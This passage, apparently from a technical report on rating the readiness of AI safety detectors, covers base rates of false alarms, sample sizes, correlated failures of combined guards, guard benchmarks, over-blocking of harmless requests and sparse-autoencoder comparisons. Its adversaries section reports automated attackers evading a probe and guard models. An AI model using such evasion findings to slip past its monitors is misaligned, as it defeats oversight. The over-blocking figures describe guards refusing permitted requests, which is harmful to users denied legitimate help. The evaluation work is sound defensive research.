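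Yang's results show how much the task can matter. One of the detectors was a set of 174 hand-written rules that match dangerous patterns in the text of an action. The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two collections that their developers had used to tune or patch them, but 46 of 87 (52.9%) in a third collection, about cloud accounts and software supply chains. No attacker was involved; the rules had not been written for that kind of action. A single readiness level for the rule set would hide this difference.

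Evidence from other teams counts if their task, data and access are similar. Otherwise every team would have to produce all its own evidence, and a general rating would be impossible. A rating for "teams with a hosted API" describes what those teams have shown, and each new team still has to check how similar its own case is.

### Six caps

As in the scale of Vasquez and colleagues, a technique's level can be capped. The cap is 4 if the team has no reason to prefer the technique or cannot test it properly in its own setting. The cap is 6 if the tests went well but give too little reason to trust the technique in live operation.

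| Cap | Test | Limit if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Can the team run the technique on the system it wants to protect, with the access it has now? | 4 |
| Representative labelled data | Does the team have labelled harmful and harmless cases that match its own use? | 4 |
| Advantage over a simple baseline | At the same false-positive rate, does the technique beat the cheapest workable alternative on accuracy, cost or speed? | 4 |
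| Replication | Has a group other than the developer measured similar error rates? | 6 |
| Adversaries | If anyone gains by evading the technique, have skilled people who know how it works tried to, with a stated amount of effort? | 6 |
| Maintenance | Does somebody repeat the tests and reset the threshold when the model, the technique or the traffic changes? | 6 |

The final level is the lowest of the evidence level and any caps that apply. If the bank's probe has completed a live pilot but nobody has tried to evade it, its level is 6, because fraudsters have a motive to evade it. If the bank also ran the pilot without any labelled chats of its own, the level is 4.

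Unlike the scale of Vasquez and colleagues, this one counts missing information as a "no", so a supplier gains nothing by leaving out bad news. However, the stricter rule underrates techniques that companies use carefully but never write about.

**Access.** Most interpretability methods fail this test on closed models, as *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) observes. Probing a second model removes the cap on the rating if the task is to detect something in the text and the rating names that model.

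**Representative labelled data.** Test data that looks representative can still mislead. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms. Language models wrote all 2,332 test messages. The service caught 93.6% of the harmful messages written by Anthropic's Claude and 89.5% of those by Google's Gemini, but only 19 of 28 (67.9%) written by Alibaba's Qwen. The Qwen sample is small, and Tuzhykov cannot say how the service would do on messages written by people. The service also caught 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of reports by bystanders. Tuzhykov sent the bystander reports without the settings that the service offers for them. A platform that relies on bystander reports would need to include them in its test data.

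**Advantage over a simple baseline.** The simplest baseline may be to add nothing, because the model already refuses many harmful requests. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, compared seven guards and activation monitors with this baseline. All seven were better at flagging requests the model would have refused anyway than at flagging those it would have answered, but a detector helps only with the second group.

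The comparison also has to use equal false-alarm rates. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) first set a probe's threshold on plainly worded harmless prompts. At that threshold, the probe flagged 72% of one kind of reworded harmful prompt that the model had answered and 79% of another. This apparently large gain disappeared when the paper compared monitors with the model's own refusals at the same false-alarm rate on reworded prompts.

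**Replication.** An adopting team's own measurements count here if somebody else developed the technique. Outside tests are often only partly independent. The published documentation for Tuteliq's model covers a different version than its service runs, and states that no figures come from a third party. Tuzhykov's test fills part of that gap, but the company that paid for it was working for Tuteliq, which also supplied free access. Tuteliq could correct factual errors but had no editorial control. The test is therefore independent enough to lift the cap for the harms it covered, as long as the rating mentions the connection to Tuteliq.

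**Adversaries.** A good score on ordinary data gives little assurance that a technique will stop someone trying to evade it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, trained a probe that separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93. It blocked none of the prompts that an automated attacker had adapted to it. Against a guard model in the same experiment, one attacker succeeded 3% of the time, and a second succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort. A reported level should therefore specify which attackers were tested and how much effort they used. The cap does not apply where nobody gains by evasion, such as with a filter for phone numbers that customers have typed by accident.

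**Maintenance.** Teams may not notice when a supplier changes a model or the software around it. Yang asked a supplier for one version of a model and received another in 50 of 112 batches of requests. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was a field that recorded the model's name on each call. Tuteliq released updates almost daily during Tuzhykov's study. Tuzhykov sent identical requests before and after one update that changed only the software around the model. After the update, 18 harmful messages in a set of 443 gained a flag and 2 lost one. That was an improvement, but a team would want to know about a change in either direction.

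### Rare harm and false alarms

A detector can easily pass a benchmark and still be unusable, because benchmarks contain a far higher share of harmful requests than real traffic. If a service receives a million requests a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, a detector that catches 90% of the harmful requests and flags 1% of the harmless ones will flag 90 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones each day.

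- Harmful requests: 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100, of which the detector flags 90.
- Harmless requests: 999,900, of which it flags 1%, or 9,999.

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, or about 1 in 112. If a reviewer needs one minute per flag, the day's flags take 168 hours, which is full-time work for 21 people. Automatically refusing flagged requests would avoid this review but block almost 10,000 legitimate requests every day.

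With p for the share of requests that are harmful, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate, the share of correct flags is:

correct flags = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Perfect detection would add only ten correct flags a day, and still only about 1% of flags would be correct. To make half of the flags correct, the team would have to cut false positives to 90 a day, a rate of about 0.009%.

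Tuzhykov's results show the same effect in a real product. On test sets with about as many harmful as harmless English messages, between 96% and 100% of flags were correct, depending on the type of harm. If 1% of messages were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, 18% to 36% of flags would be correct for the three types of harm that produced any false alarms. The harmless test messages were meant to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms. But the share of harmful messages in ordinary traffic may be much lower than 1%, which would reduce the percentage of correct flags.

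Sending the flags to a second detector can help. Suppose a judge re-examines the 10,089 flagged requests, keeps 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly keeps 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves 81 correct flags and about 100 false ones, far fewer to review. However, the first detector has already misclassified every harmless request that reaches the judge, so the judge may misclassify many of them too. If it wrongly keeps 10% of them, about 1,000 false flags remain and only 7.5% of all flags are correct. A team should measure the judge's false-positive rate on the requests that the first detector flags, since its rate on ordinary traffic will probably be lower.

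### How many test cases a claim needs

Suppose a guard misses none of 300 harmful test cases. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, since a detector that misses 1 case in 200 would pass this test about 22% of the time. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. The usual convention is to ask which value of m would make that chance 5%:

(1 − m)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so m ≈ 0.01

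A test of 300 cases with no misses supports a miss rate below about 1%, at 95% confidence. When there are no misses in n cases, this upper limit is approximately 3/n, so a claim of 0.1% needs about 3,000 cases without a miss. With three misses in 300 cases, the observed rate is 1%, but the upper limit rises to about 2.6%.

The same calculation applies to false positives. For three types of harm, Tuteliq's service flagged none of the 115 to 118 harmless English messages. Tuzhykov calculates that the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.2%. This is higher than the 2.6% or so given by the 3/n rule because Tuzhykov used a two-sided interval, which is more cautious. If the rate were 3.2% and 1% of messages were harmful, only about one flag in five would be correct.

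Harmless cases are easy to collect, because almost all traffic is harmless. To support the false-positive rate of 0.009% from the example above, a team would need about 33,000 harmless requests with no false flags, which is tedious but possible. Harmful cases are the bottleneck, because if 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, a team would have to read about three million random requests to find 300. A pilot on 2% of the traffic would receive about two harmful requests a day and take five months to reach 300. Most teams will have to write, buy or generate harmful cases instead, and the data cap will then depend on how closely those cases resemble real abuse.

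The formula holds only if the cases are independent and come from the same population as the live traffic. Three hundred rewordings of ten requests may carry little more information than ten cases, and ten cases without a miss support only the claim that the miss rate is below 26%. Tuzhykov warns of a mild form of this problem, because some messages were edited versions of others and the models wrote many of the messages in batches of five. The formula also doesn't apply to attackers, who don't draw requests at random and can keep using whichever one got through.

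### Detectors that fail together

Teams often combine detectors in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two detectors each miss 10% of harmful cases and their failures are independent, both will miss only 1% of those cases (0.1 × 0.1). *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this reasoning to ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time, which would all fail together once in ten billion times. If the ten always fail in the same conditions, they fail together 10% of the time, so using all ten is no safer than using one.

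Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods and tentatively concluded that the methods share many weaknesses. For example, learning from human feedback has almost the same weaknesses as two related training methods. Their comparison is based on argument rather than measurement. It covers methods for making a model behave well, so it does not show whether detectors also share weaknesses.

For two detectors with miss rates m₁ and m₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact relation:

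joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two detectors' misses on the same inputs. It is 0 if they miss cases independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same cases. With two miss rates of 10%, the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. In Yang's study, the median correlation between pairs of judges was 0.43 when a "review" verdict counted as a miss. That value gives a joint miss rate of 4.9%, nearly five times the 1% expected if the misses were independent.

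Yang's direct counts support this. Two judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, and both missed the same 5.2%. If their misses were independent, that figure would be 1.1%. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent detectors. When both judges have the same miss rate, this number is the logarithm of the joint miss rate divided by the logarithm of the single miss rate. It is 1.32 for this pair, so the second judge added about a third as much as an independent one would have. Choosing a judge from another company brought no clear improvement.

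A judge combined with the hand-written rules did much better, missing 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. Yang had too little data to rule out a moderate connection between the failures, but a pattern matcher and a language model would plausibly miss different cases. Different weaknesses are useful only if the second detector is reasonably good, and these rules missed more than half of the dangerous actions in the unfamiliar collection. Making the rules more accurate doesn't necessarily improve the combination either. An extra package of rules cut the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting "review" as a miss, but caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed.

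Karne found a similar pattern among guards and activation monitors, where 15 of 21 pairs missed the same cases more often than they would have if their misses were independent. Combining detectors also increases false alarms. Two detectors that each have a false-positive rate of 1% can together flag up to 2% of harmless requests, so a team that wants to stay at 1% has to make each one less sensitive. When Karne held the combined false-positive rate at 1%, all seven detectors together missed more cases than the best one alone.

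Some inputs are probably hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had people independently write programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places. Yang could not determine how much of the overlap between judges comes from difficult cases, with estimates ranging from 32% to 62% depending on the method.

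A team should therefore measure the joint miss rate of its finished system instead of multiplying published figures. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a complete stack of seven safeguards, and wherever the data allowed a comparison, the stack's failure rate was higher than the estimate calculated from its parts. Similarly, under NASA's guidance for hardware, an assembly gets a lower readiness level than any of its parts if engineers have never put them together.

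### Readiness levels and safety cases

A readiness level describes the evidence for one technique, whereas a safety case is an argument that a particular system is safe enough in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The method has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Engineers start by listing what could go wrong, then estimate the risks, choose controls, decide how much risk is acceptable, and set out an argument that links each claim to evidence.

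One hazard for the bank might be that the assistant helps a caller empty someone else's account. The safety case would cover login checks, transfer limits and staff training as well as the probe. A level 9 probe that misses 10% of fraud requests may be inadequate if it is the only protection, while a level 5 probe may be good enough if transfer limits keep the possible loss small. The readiness level helps a reader judge one piece of evidence in the safety case, but it cannot show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

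Some safety cases would put much more weight on a single technique. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers a safety case that depends on understanding a model's internals well enough to rule out harmful aims, and in 2025 it judged interpretability very far from providing the confidence needed. The same probe could be ready to flag fraud but far from ready to rule out harmful aims, which is another reason for a readiness rating to name the task.

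Feakins and colleagues criticise many recent safety cases for advanced AI for relying mainly on tests done at release. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test flights went well. They want a safety case to begin with a system's design and continue until its retirement. Otherwise it risks becoming "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made. The same criticism applies to readiness levels, which also rest largely on tests. An adopting team faces a further difficulty because it did not make the early decisions about the model and may know little about them. It can write a full safety case for its own product, but it has to rely on what the developer discloses about the underlying model.

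According to ECSS, European space projects use readiness levels in their early phases to inform the project manager about the risk of adopting a new technology for a critical function. Engineers then track the technology in a list of critical items instead. A team adopting an AI safety technique needs to keep using the level for longer, because a model update or a new kind of attack can lower it long after launch.

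## Benchmark tests of classifier guards

A benchmark for guards is a fixed collection of texts that people or language models have labelled harmful or harmless. Researchers run a guard on the collection and compare its verdicts with the labels. *AprielGuard* (2025), a report on a guard of that name, uses public datasets that range from about a thousand prompts to several thousand conversations. Guards divide harm into incompatible categories, so the report compares them only on whether they classify a text as harmful. This comparison works for every guard, but it doesn't show which one would best apply a particular team's rules.

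The usual summary score is F1, which combines the share of harmful cases the guard flags with the share of its flags that are correct. If half the cases in a benchmark are harmful, and d is the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then:

F1 = 2d / (1 + d + f)

On a benchmark where half the texts are harmful, a guard that flags every text has an F1 of 0.67, and one that flags half of them at random has an F1 of about 0.5. An F1 of 0.6 may therefore come from a guard that cannot tell harmful texts from harmless ones.

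### The main guards in late 2026

The best-known open guards come with a fixed list of harms. Meta's Llama Guard outputs "safe", or "unsafe" with codes from a list of 14 hazard categories (Mozilla.ai, *Llama Guard*). The current version, Llama Guard 4, dates from April 2025 (Hugging Face, 2025). It has 12 billion parameters and accepts images as well as text (NVIDIA, *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*). Google has separate guards for text, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and for images, with 4 billion (Google DeepMind, *ShieldGemma 2*). Alibaba's Qwen team offers Qwen3Guard in three sizes, each with one variant for finished text and another that checks a reply as it streams out. Alibaba's paid cloud service uses the same technology.

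Newer guards, like OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, let the team using them write the rules. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) added ready-made policies for products with teenage users. Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter guard from Mistral AI, takes a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote physical violence?" Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* explains that the model compares its probabilities for "yes" and "no" and returns a score, so the team can set its own threshold. In October 2026 the company Musubi released PolicyLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that scores a text against several categories of a policy in one pass.

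Cloud providers sell guards as services, including Microsoft's Azure Content Safety, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and OpenAI's moderation interface. The customer sends text and gets back a verdict, often without a score, and so has no threshold to adjust. Detailed error rates can be hard to find. OpenAI published evaluation details for a child-safety image classifier in November 2026, and *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) called this a rare move in that field.

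Developers usually publish comparisons that favour their own guards. Mistral, for example, reports that Shieldstral matches or beats open guards up to seven times its size on samples held out of training. Testing on such samples prevents a guard from scoring well by memorising the answers, but it doesn't show how the guard would do on texts from a different source, in a different style and under different rules.

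### Rules from particular industries

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) based *POLY-GUARD* on more than 150 policy documents, whereas most benchmarks use a general list of harms that their creators drew up. The documents include platform rules, guidance from financial regulators, opinions of bar associations and the EU's AI Act. The team extracted over 1,000 rules in eight domains from them. Language models with weak safety training then wrote requests that broke each rule, along with harmless requests on the same subjects. The benchmark has more than 100,000 cases, including both single requests and whole conversations.

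Nineteen guards were run on the collection. For five of them, the table gives the percentage of harmful cases detected, followed by the percentage of harmless cases flagged.

| Guard | Messaging on social media | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 85 / 39 | 77 / 1 | 64 / 3 | 50 / 33 | 86 / 29 |
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 82 / 48 | 86 / 4 | 74 / 11 | 55 / 17 | 90 / 22 |
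| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 55 / 22 | 61 / 47 | 66 / 67 | 29 / 20 | 76 / 6 |
| Bedrock Guardrails (Amazon) | 28 / 15 | 53 / 12 | 33 / 11 | 37 / 31 | 80 / 19 |
| LLM Guard, using GPT-4o | 78 / 25 | 76 / <1 | 56 / 1 | 33 / 2 | 90 / 25 |

The detection rates are the published ones. The false-positive rates follow from the published F1 scores, because the collection is balanced between harmful and harmless cases and the formula above can be solved for f:

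f = 2d / F1 − 1 − d

They are approximate, since some of the F1 scores may be averages over many categories of harm.

No guard in the table is best in every domain. Llama Guard 4 does well on cybersecurity, with few false alarms, but in law it flags harmless requests about as often as harmful ones, so its cybersecurity results are a poor guide for a legal software company. Azure Content Safety, which is not in the table, detected 13% of the harmful messages on social media, 2% of the cybersecurity cases and none of the finance cases. The near-zero scores may reflect the service's purpose rather than its quality, since a service built to catch hate or violence has no particular reason to flag insider trading, but they still mean that customers are unprotected in those domains.

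Part of the variation probably comes from how the researchers made the harmless cases. They usually rewrote a harmful text so that it kept its subject but no longer broke the rule, which produces difficult cases. For finance and law, however, they had a model write ordinary professional questions from scratch. WildGuard's false-positive rate was 1% in finance and 39% in messaging, perhaps partly because the finance questions were easier.

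Kang and colleagues also drew a doubtful conclusion from F1 scores. They report that the smallest version of Llama Guard 3, with 1 billion parameters, had a higher average F1 than the 8-billion version (0.485 against 0.423), and take this as evidence that larger guards are not always better. But the small model detected between 44% and 53% of harmful cases in every domain, and its F1 scores imply that it flagged roughly the same share of harmless ones, so it did no better than guessing. The larger model scored lower because it flagged too few cases in several domains, yet it detected 70% of the cybersecurity cases with a false-positive rate of about 1%.

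A newer version of a guard can be worse at detecting some harms. On rules from Instagram, the average F1 of the Llama Guard series rose from 0.29 in version 1 to 0.61 in version 4, largely because later versions cover more kinds of harm. On hate speech, however, F1 fell from 0.78 in version 3 to 0.73 in version 4. A team that upgrades for the wider coverage should rerun its tests on the harms the old version handled well.

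The study dates from mid-2025, so the cloud services may have changed since, and its policies come mostly from Western institutions. Its most durable result is that a guard's scores vary between domains, so a bank or a school can learn very little from a single average.

### Predicting a guard's errors on new data

A team could measure how well its guard performs on live traffic by labelling a sample, but many companies promise customers that nobody will read their messages. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a Microsoft study, tested whether a second model could predict which of a guard's verdicts are wrong without labels from the new traffic.

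The study ran three open guards on 13 public datasets and recorded whether each verdict was right. It then gave each error predictor labelled examples from twelve of the datasets and tested it on the thirteenth, repeating this until every dataset had been held out once. The best predictors were versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 given an instruction and ten examples.

| Guard | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Accuracy of the best error predictor |
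|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 10% | 59% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 7% | 46% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69% | 6% | 49% | 83% |

Averaged over the datasets, each guard missed about half of what it should have flagged. This is partly because only two of the 13 datasets consist of plainly harmful requests. Most of the others test for manipulation of the model, such as instructions hidden in a document, which a guard trained on harmful content may never have learned to recognise. A team that wants only a content filter should therefore expect a lower miss rate, but not a team that also relies on its guard to catch hidden instructions.

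The baseline for judging the predictor is the guard's own accuracy, which is how often someone would be right by assuming that every verdict was correct. For Granite Guardian, the baseline was 58%, and GPT-5.4 as the predictor was right 84% of the time. The gain was smaller for the two better guards, and for Qwen3Guard the best predictor beat the baseline on only six of the 13 datasets.

Much of the improvement may come from GPT-5.4 being a far more capable model than a guard with 2 billion parameters. Predicting that a "safe" verdict is wrong amounts to classifying the text as harmful, so an error predictor with 84% accuracy is in effect a classifier with 84% accuracy.

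Faulkner and colleagues also trained smaller, cheaper predictors to estimate the probability that each verdict is correct. On unfamiliar datasets, even in the best case, these probabilities differed from the actual share of correct verdicts by about 20 percentage points on average, so a team can't use them to estimate its guard's accuracy on unlabelled traffic. The probabilities were more useful for ranking verdicts. If a system accepted only the most trustworthy verdicts and sent the rest to another check, it could keep between 24% and 36% of them, depending on the guard, with at most 10% of those wrong. The other check would still have to handle roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the traffic, which limits how much work the guard saves. Faulkner and colleagues recommend the method for this kind of routing, but not as a substitute for measuring performance directly.

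Guards do even worse on records of what AI agents did, where the harm may lie in a sequence of actions and no single message looks alarming. *StepGuard* (2026) compares guards across three benchmarks of complete records. Qwen3Guard had an average F1 of 0.19 and Llama Guard 3 had 0.16, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.84. The paper introduces a competing guard, so its results for that guard call for caution, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and the two older guards is too large to attribute to this conflict of interest. A team that moves from a chatbot to an agent should treat its chat guard as untested.

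### Which refusals belong to the guard

When a protected system refuses a harmful request, either the guard has blocked it or the model behind the guard has declined. Published results often count both as successes of the guard. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) separates them. A blocking guard replaces the model's reply with a fixed message, so an evaluator can count exact copies of that message and attribute the remaining refusals to the model. The evaluator can do this with stored replies, without running new queries.

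They placed WildGuard in front of two open models and sent harmful requests in a disguised form. In one test the guard blocked 28 of 100 prompts, and the model refused 34 of those that got through:

guard's share = 28 / (28 + 34) = 45%

Across four combinations of model and disguise, the guard accounted for 41% to 45% of refusals and the model for the rest. The researchers then repeated the tests but gave the guard the original request in plain words, before it was disguised. The guard blocked 98 of 100 requests and the model refused about one more, which raised the guard's share to 99%. The proportion of prompts that produced a harmful answer fell from 25–48% to 1%.

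No deployed guard could achieve the second result, because the plain request exists only in the evaluator's files. The mistake is easy to make with code like that published for one defence, which has a single field for the prompt and so can't distinguish what the attacker sent from what the benchmark recorded. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in four other sets of test code. Anyone who relies on a published score needs to check which text the guard received and in which form, since a text-only guard can't inspect images.

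Zhang and colleagues note that the share describes how the refusals that occurred were divided up, not how much harm the guard prevented, because the model might have refused the blocked requests anyway. Karne's finding that guards are better at flagging requests the model would refuse makes this a serious possibility. To learn what the guard adds, a team has to run the same prompts with and without it and compare the number of harmful answers.

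### Over-blocking

In the same study, the guard that caught more harmful requests in plainly worded text also blocked more harmless ones. WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests, and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81. But WildGuard also blocked 13 of 100 ordinary harmless prompts and 78 of 100 harmless prompts chosen because they look dangerous, while Llama Guard 3 blocked 1 and 10, respectively. A team that looked only at the results for harmful requests would pick WildGuard, but a helpline for drug users or a forum for security engineers, where many innocent questions sound alarming, would probably find it unusable at that setting.

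WildGuard's false-positive rate ranges from about 1% on the finance questions of Kang and colleagues to 78% on these hard prompts. Both figures are valid because they come from different sets of harmless texts.

The same family of guards can even appear too strict in one benchmark and too lenient in another. In *TRACE*, which tested 18 guards, the ShieldGemma models wrongly flagged harmless content far more often than they missed harmful content. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, the smallest ShieldGemma detected under 3% of the harmful messages on social media and none of the harmful requests in finance or law. The two sets of tests may have used different instructions, thresholds and model sizes. Some guards are more balanced. On prompts in *TRACE*, PolyGuard-8B, which is unrelated to the benchmark with a similar name, missed 9.6% of harmful cases and flagged 9.1% of harmless ones, a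 rate that would interrupt about one harmless request in eleven.

A guard trained for a narrow task can have a much lower false-positive rate. Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, trained a small guard to separate legitimate Chinese questions about law and compliance from harmful ones that use the same vocabulary. The underlying model wrongly flagged 85 of 238 harmless test questions (36%) before this training and 1 (0.42%) after it.

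With one error in 238 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 0.01% to 2.3%. A service with a million harmless requests a day could therefore see between roughly 100 and 23,000 false alarms daily. Luck can't plausibly explain the drop from 85 errors to 1, so the test establishes that training helped, but not that the guard is good enough for a busy service.

The training also lowered the model's accuracy on a general Chinese safety test of 2,100 questions, from 60% to 57%. Chen raised it to slightly above its original level by mixing general examples back into the training data. A team that tunes a guard on its own false alarms should keep a general test set to check for the same effect.

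### Other languages and speed

Much of the evidence on languages other than English comes from companies that make guards. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from another group at Alibaba, includes multilingual tests in its comparison with rival models. NVIDIA offers a multilingual guard built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and trained on synthetic data. Developers' tests are useful for drawing up a shortlist, but the developer chooses the languages, the test sets and often the settings of its competitors' guards. Chen's study is about Chinese, and its untuned models performed poorly. A second one wrongly flagged 215 of the 238 harmless questions. But neither model was a widely used guard, and without a matching English test it is unclear how much of the problem came from the language and how much from the legal vocabulary. A team with users in Thai or Swahili should assume that English results don't transfer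 until tests on its own sample show that they do.

Speed matters because a guard that checks requests before the model sees them delays every user. In Chen's comparison, guards that write out their verdict, such as Llama Guard and WildGuard, take roughly 200 to 600 milliseconds, while small models that produce a score in a single step take about 35 to 50. Reflection AI's model Beam took about as long as the slower guards to produce its first token, so adding one of them could easily double the wait. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, estimate that generative models take seconds per check, too slow for live chat. They were launching a faster alternative, but the estimate is believable for models that reason about a policy before they answer. All these numbers vary with hardware and text length, so a team has to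 time the guard on its own servers.

### Levels that benchmarks can support

A benchmark that includes a simpler baseline can take a guard to level 3. The study by Kang and colleagues comes close for several guards, because LLM Guard passes the text to a general model, GPT-4o, much as a prompted judge would. The specialised guards do not compare well with it. In finance, WildGuard detected 77% of harmful cases and GPT-4o detected 76%, and both raised hardly any false alarms. A team would have to justify WildGuard by its cost or speed, both of which the team can measure in an afternoon.

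Most teams can build the prototype for level 4 quickly, since open guards are easy to download and the cloud services need only an account.

A public benchmark will rarely support level 5. A Chinese legal advice service might argue that Chen's test set is close enough to its own traffic, but it would still need harmless questions from its own users to measure the guard's false-positive rate. No benchmark, however large, can support level 6 or above.

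The cap for lack of replication lifts only when two groups have tested a guard on the same kind of task and found similar error rates. Outside tests exist for Llama Guard, WildGuard, Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard, but that alone does not lift the cap, because a single guard's error rates vary widely between test sets.

A bad benchmark result is more decisive than a good one. If a guard can't separate harmful from harmless cases in the domain closest to a team's own, the team can drop it without paying anyone to label messages.

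## Comparisons of sparse autoencoders with simpler methods

A team with labelled examples and access to a model's activations can fit a linear probe in minutes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) adds a second network between the activations and the classifier, which still needs the labelled examples. The SAE is worth adding only if it reduces the classifier's errors or lets the team do something a probe can't.

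Researchers often judge SAEs by measures such as how accurately the decoder reconstructs the activations. These measures can't show whether the features match the concepts a model really uses, because nobody has a list of those concepts. Testing SAEs on a task with known answers avoids this problem. If a cheaper method does the task equally well, a team has no reason to pay for an SAE for that task, even if the SAE's features are interesting.

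### The price of an SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, took about 12 hours on one NVIDIA A100 processor to train each SAE on 500 million tokens, which would cost $24 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A team rarely knows in advance which layer and how many active features will suit its task, so it might train 20 SAEs, which would take 240 hours and cost $480. The models in that study had 2 and 8 billion parameters, and training SAEs for larger models costs more. Staff time will probably cost more than the hardware, since somebody has to collect the activations, compare the SAEs and obtain descriptions of the features, of which each SAE for Llama 3 8B had 131,072.

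An SAE also adds computation for every token. With 4,096 entries in the activation vector and 131,072 features, the encoder performs about 537 million multiplications, roughly 7% of the number the 8-billion-parameter model performs per token. A linear probe performs 4,096. A team that uses only 16 features can skip computing the others if each feature has its own threshold, but a Top-K SAE has to compute all of them to find the largest.

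A team that uses a published SAE does not have to train its own. Besides Goodfire's SAEs, public collections include Google's Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen Scope for Alibaba's Qwen models. A team can look at features from several collections on Neuronpedia before it installs anything.

### A comparison on 113 tasks

For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 datasets that each pose a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one statement follows from another. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B, took the activations of the last token at one layer, and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

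To build an SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" training examples, then fitted a logistic regression to those features. Five baselines used the raw activations:

- logistic regression, which is an ordinary linear probe
- logistic regression on a compressed version of the activations
- nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training examples
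- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

With so many versions of each method, some SAE probe would beat the baselines on some datasets by luck. The study therefore selected the method with the highest AUROC on validation data, as a team choosing a detector might, and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. It did this once with only the baselines and again with SAE probes added. If SAEs are useful, adding the probes should raise the test AUROC.

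Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE probes to help most when the training data were poor, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn the wrong thing.

| Condition | Training or test data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples | Adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
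| Imbalance | "Yes" cases make up 5% to 95% of examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe no better on average than logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | Eight tasks with translated, altered or harder test texts | SAE probe worse on average than logistic regression |

For label noise and distribution shift, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. In the other conditions, the selection procedure chose SAE probes on 14 of the 113 datasets in the standard condition and on up to 40 in the harder ones, but these probes did no better on the test data than the baselines they replaced.

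A team that relies on an SAE feature's description may have no warning that the feature will fail under distribution shift. In one case, the task was to recognise texts that mention a living room. A feature that seemed to stand for exactly this had an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts but 0.64 on French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

The design slightly favours the baselines, since Kantamneni and colleagues chose the layer where the baselines worked best. SAE probes might have won a few more tasks at other layers. The study also reported AUROC rather than error rates at a fixed threshold.

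### Gains that disappeared with better baselines

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE classifiers slightly outperformed ordinary probes. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for reasons their results differed. Bricken's team used a single dataset, which might have been one of the few that favour SAEs. It also took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, while the Kantamneni team's main tests on the 113 datasets used only the last token.

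Kantamneni and colleagues tried the whole-text method on 60 of their datasets. The share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the SAE probes now used the whole text while the baselines still used only the last token. When the researchers added a baseline probe that learns how much weight to give each token, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. Bricken's team had also used the whole text for its baseline, by taking the highest value of each entry in the activation vector across all tokens. This baseline worked poorly when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it.

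A 2025 result by Gallifant and colleagues has a similar problem. Their SAE classifiers outperformed probes on safety-related datasets, but the probes saw only the last token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, agrees that the choice of baseline matters but warns against attributing the whole disagreement to it, because the studies also used different features and classifiers.

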